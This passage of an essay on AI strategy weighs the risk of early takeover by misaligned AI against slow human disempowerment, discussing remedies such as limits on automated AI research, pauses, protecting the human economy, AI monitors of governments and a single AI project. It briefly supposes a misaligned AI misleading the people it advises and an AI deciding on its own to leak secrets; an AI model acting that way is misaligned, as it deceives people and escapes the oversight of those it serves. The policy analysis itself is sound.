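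The summit survey offers some evidence about what specialists now consider neglected. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from taking over with the help of AI. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more money or staff. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked behind advocacy and policy.

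One critic replied that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, and that several widely read memos at the event had promoted work on AI-enabled takeover. An organiser accepted that this might have influenced some answers but thought many attendees had formed their views beforehand. Wanting more spending on the risk of human takeovers also does not amount to supporting work on slow decline, since many such takeovers would be quick.

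Urgency is usually a reason to work on the early risk first, because work that arrives after a loss of control is useless. On Critch's dates, most of the early risk falls before 2030, but he spends only a day or a day and a half a week on the control problem. He believes he is good at anticipating technology and would rather prepare for a problem that may not be obvious for another five to ten years. That is a sensible choice for one person, but it depends on enough other people working on the early risk.

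A distant problem can also need early work. A new tax may take several years to pass, and an international agreement may take ten. If slow decline became irreversible in 2035, negotiations on a treaty to prevent it might have to begin before anyone knew whether humanity would survive the early risk.

### Waiting for slow problems to appear

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most work on slow decline can wait. By the time a takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes visible, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be resisting any response. People can watch a slow decline as it happens, and by then they will understand it better than anyone does today and have far more capable AI to help. If it threatened everyone, everyone would also have a strong motive to stop it.

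A similar argument came up in the discussion of Christiano's numbers. One reader suggested that preventing humanity from "going crazy" might be a good opportunity, because the risk seemed comparable to takeover and very few people were working on it. Another replied that this danger would come later, after people had access to a huge amount of superhuman AI labour, so work done now would probably affect it less.

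Slow decline would take away people's means of responding to it, because they would lose the influence they have as workers, officials and taxpayers. In the sequence 80,000 Hours describes, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI do better than their rivals. Officials later find that they no longer understand the systems well enough to change them, and clear signs of harm may appear only after that.

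Waiting therefore works only if convincing evidence arrives while people can still act on it. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists still disagree about whether AI explains the fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and this is one of the easier effects to measure. Agreeing that AI had made governments less responsive would probably take longer.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. More time therefore does not automatically produce a better response. This counts against Davidson's argument, because slow decline would resemble climate change more than COVID-19. Davidson can reply that governments had no superhuman advisers for either problem.

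His own attempt to make the best case for slow decline gives a reason better advice might not be enough. In that story, AI companies do less and less research into what people are losing, and people treat warnings as attacks on their status.

His argument is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Drafting a detailed welfare system now makes little sense, because nobody can describe the economy it would serve, and people in 2035 would know more and have better tools. But nobody in 2035 can go back and record how many government decisions officials made without AI in 2026. A tax on AI profits may also be easier to pass early. Work that preserves people's ability to respond should come first, and much of the rest can wait.

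### Limits on automated AI research

Critch's main remedy for the early risk is a ban on fully automated AI research that leaves most other uses of AI legal. If governments could enforce it, developers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next arrived. Legislatures and courts would also have more time to adapt, which would help with slow decline. But the ban would not stop mines, banks or armies from automating with existing AI. By preventing any one developer from pulling far ahead, it might also prolong the competition that drives slow decline.

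Broader pauses have a similar weakness. Barak notes that "pausing AI" could mean stopping the training of larger models, all capabilities research, or new deployments. If a pause bans training new models but lets companies keep selling old ones, they could compete even harder for customers before it ends. That would lower the risk of early loss of control but speed up the handover of work to AI.

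Inspectors would also have to check that a pause was being followed, and they might struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, or training from ordinary use. Very intrusive inspections could give the inspectors dangerous power. A pause could also protect the companies already in the lead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that already had nuclear weapons. Barak wants research on how to verify a pause, and he doesn't conclude that one would be a bad idea. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, includes complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

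Governments may find it easier to restrict a model's release than the research behind it. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though only after their release.

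Such restrictions can keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they don't prevent a company from using a model to build its successor. They could also make matters worse. Barak imagines a government that panics after a terrorist attack and bans the public from using new models. The best systems then exist only inside AI companies and security agencies, China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually strikes first because it believes its lead won't last. He calls this kind of outcome, where many problems combine and no single one is to blame, a "hot mess", and thinks it is the most likely way for AGI to go badly.

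### Keeping people in the economy

To reduce the slow risk, Critch wants countries to make a permanent agreement to protect what he calls the human economy, the industries that serve people but not machines. He expects successful firms in these industries to lobby for laws that keep their customers alive and well, and to support rules that require human involvement in other parts of the economy.

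Critch chose health care for his company partly because it forces developers to work out how AI can look after people while respecting their consent. Better medicine in one country is also less likely to alarm its rivals than better weapons or more persuasive media. He has a financial interest in this conclusion, though he has changed his career to act on it.

The plan gives firms a reason to care about people only while people can pay. If wages disappeared and no other income replaced them, hospitals would lose their customers, as would other businesses. A hospital that used AI for all its work might support generous health spending but still oppose rules that forced it to employ doctors. Protecting these industries would therefore also require a way to maintain people's purchasing power, and the firms' lobbying might help secure it.

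The plan does little about an early takeover. Critch suggests it helps indirectly, because people who already have better medicine and other gains from current AI will feel less need to gamble on superintelligence. Supporters of a slower pace could use that argument, though commercial success with current models also funds the next ones.

Kulveit and co-authors propose measures that cover more of society. They want researchers to measure human and AI influence over the economy, politics and culture, and to decide in advance what would count as a warning sign. They would require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue progressively and strengthen democratic procedures. They also suggest giving people AI delegates that represent their interests and keep up with other AI. Finally, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and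 AI systems serving human values.

Measurement is the easiest of these to support. It costs little, doesn't require anyone to accept a particular forecast, and would help test Davidson's belief that people will notice the decline in time. It would have little effect on the early risk unless it included measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems.

Compulsory human oversight is harder to defend. If only one country required it, that country could lose business to others, as in Critch's stories. An official who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day is also not really overseeing them. Davidson objects that keeping people in charge could be a serious mistake once there is strong evidence that AI is well aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison holds only if somebody has already shown that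 the AI is aligned, and if the AI serves the public rather than whoever controls it. A rule that had a fixed review date and lapsed if the evidence became good enough would meet part of his objection.

### AI that improves public reasoning

Some of the most promising remedies use AI to help people understand and control what is happening. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to powerful models, so that the executive branch is not the only part of government working as fast as AI allows.

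Barak thinks AI could be especially useful for monitoring governments. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a human watchdog, so officials cannot hide misconduct in large volumes of paperwork. Agencies might also be willing to show it classified files, because its memory can be erased afterwards. He prefers this to relying on an AI's own moral judgment to refuse an illegal order, because an AI inside a secure facility has little information about the wider situation and he does not want AI deciding when to leak secrets.

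These tools would help with both risks if they worked. Voters and officials who understood the danger could support limits on automated research now and better protection for their own influence later. But a misaligned AI could mislead the people it advises, so the tools depend on progress on preventing early loss of control. People also have to want honest advice, and a leader can ignore an accurate warning.

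Technical alignment research also affects both risks. Barak lists it first among the measures that would help in most bad scenarios, because governments cannot safely use AI for oversight unless they can trust it. Critch agrees that it reduces the early risk but thinks it would do little about the slow one, because of successionists. Research that makes AI truthful to everyone it affects would probably help more with slow decline than research that only makes it obey its owner.

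### One project or many

Concentrating advanced AI in a single project is the clearest case of trading one risk for another. One government, or several together, could merge the leading developers and forbid everyone else from training equally powerful models. With no close rival, the project could stop when its safeguards failed. Fewer people would hold AI capable of a devastating attack, and firms and states would face less competitive pressure to hand control to AI.

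But whoever ran the project would have extraordinary power. If its AI were obedient, its leaders could use it to dominate everyone else, and if it were misaligned, no rival system of similar strength could expose or resist it. Barak is especially worried about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or limit the best systems to a select group. He favours narrow restrictions aimed at dangers that people have measured, and wide access otherwise.

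Wide access gives more people the means to attack and leaves the pressure to automate in place. The case for it is stronger if AI helps defenders more than attackers, as Barak believes is probably true in cybersecurity. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would use the time gained from restrictions to build up virus detection, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

A single project might be worth its dangers if early loss of control were very likely and rivalry were the main cause. But if developers could keep control without it, people would be accepting a large risk of dictatorship to remove a small risk of AI takeover. Joint control by several countries, outside inspectors and a legal end date for the monopoly would reduce the danger, but the project's leaders would have to accept those limits before they had the power to refuse them.
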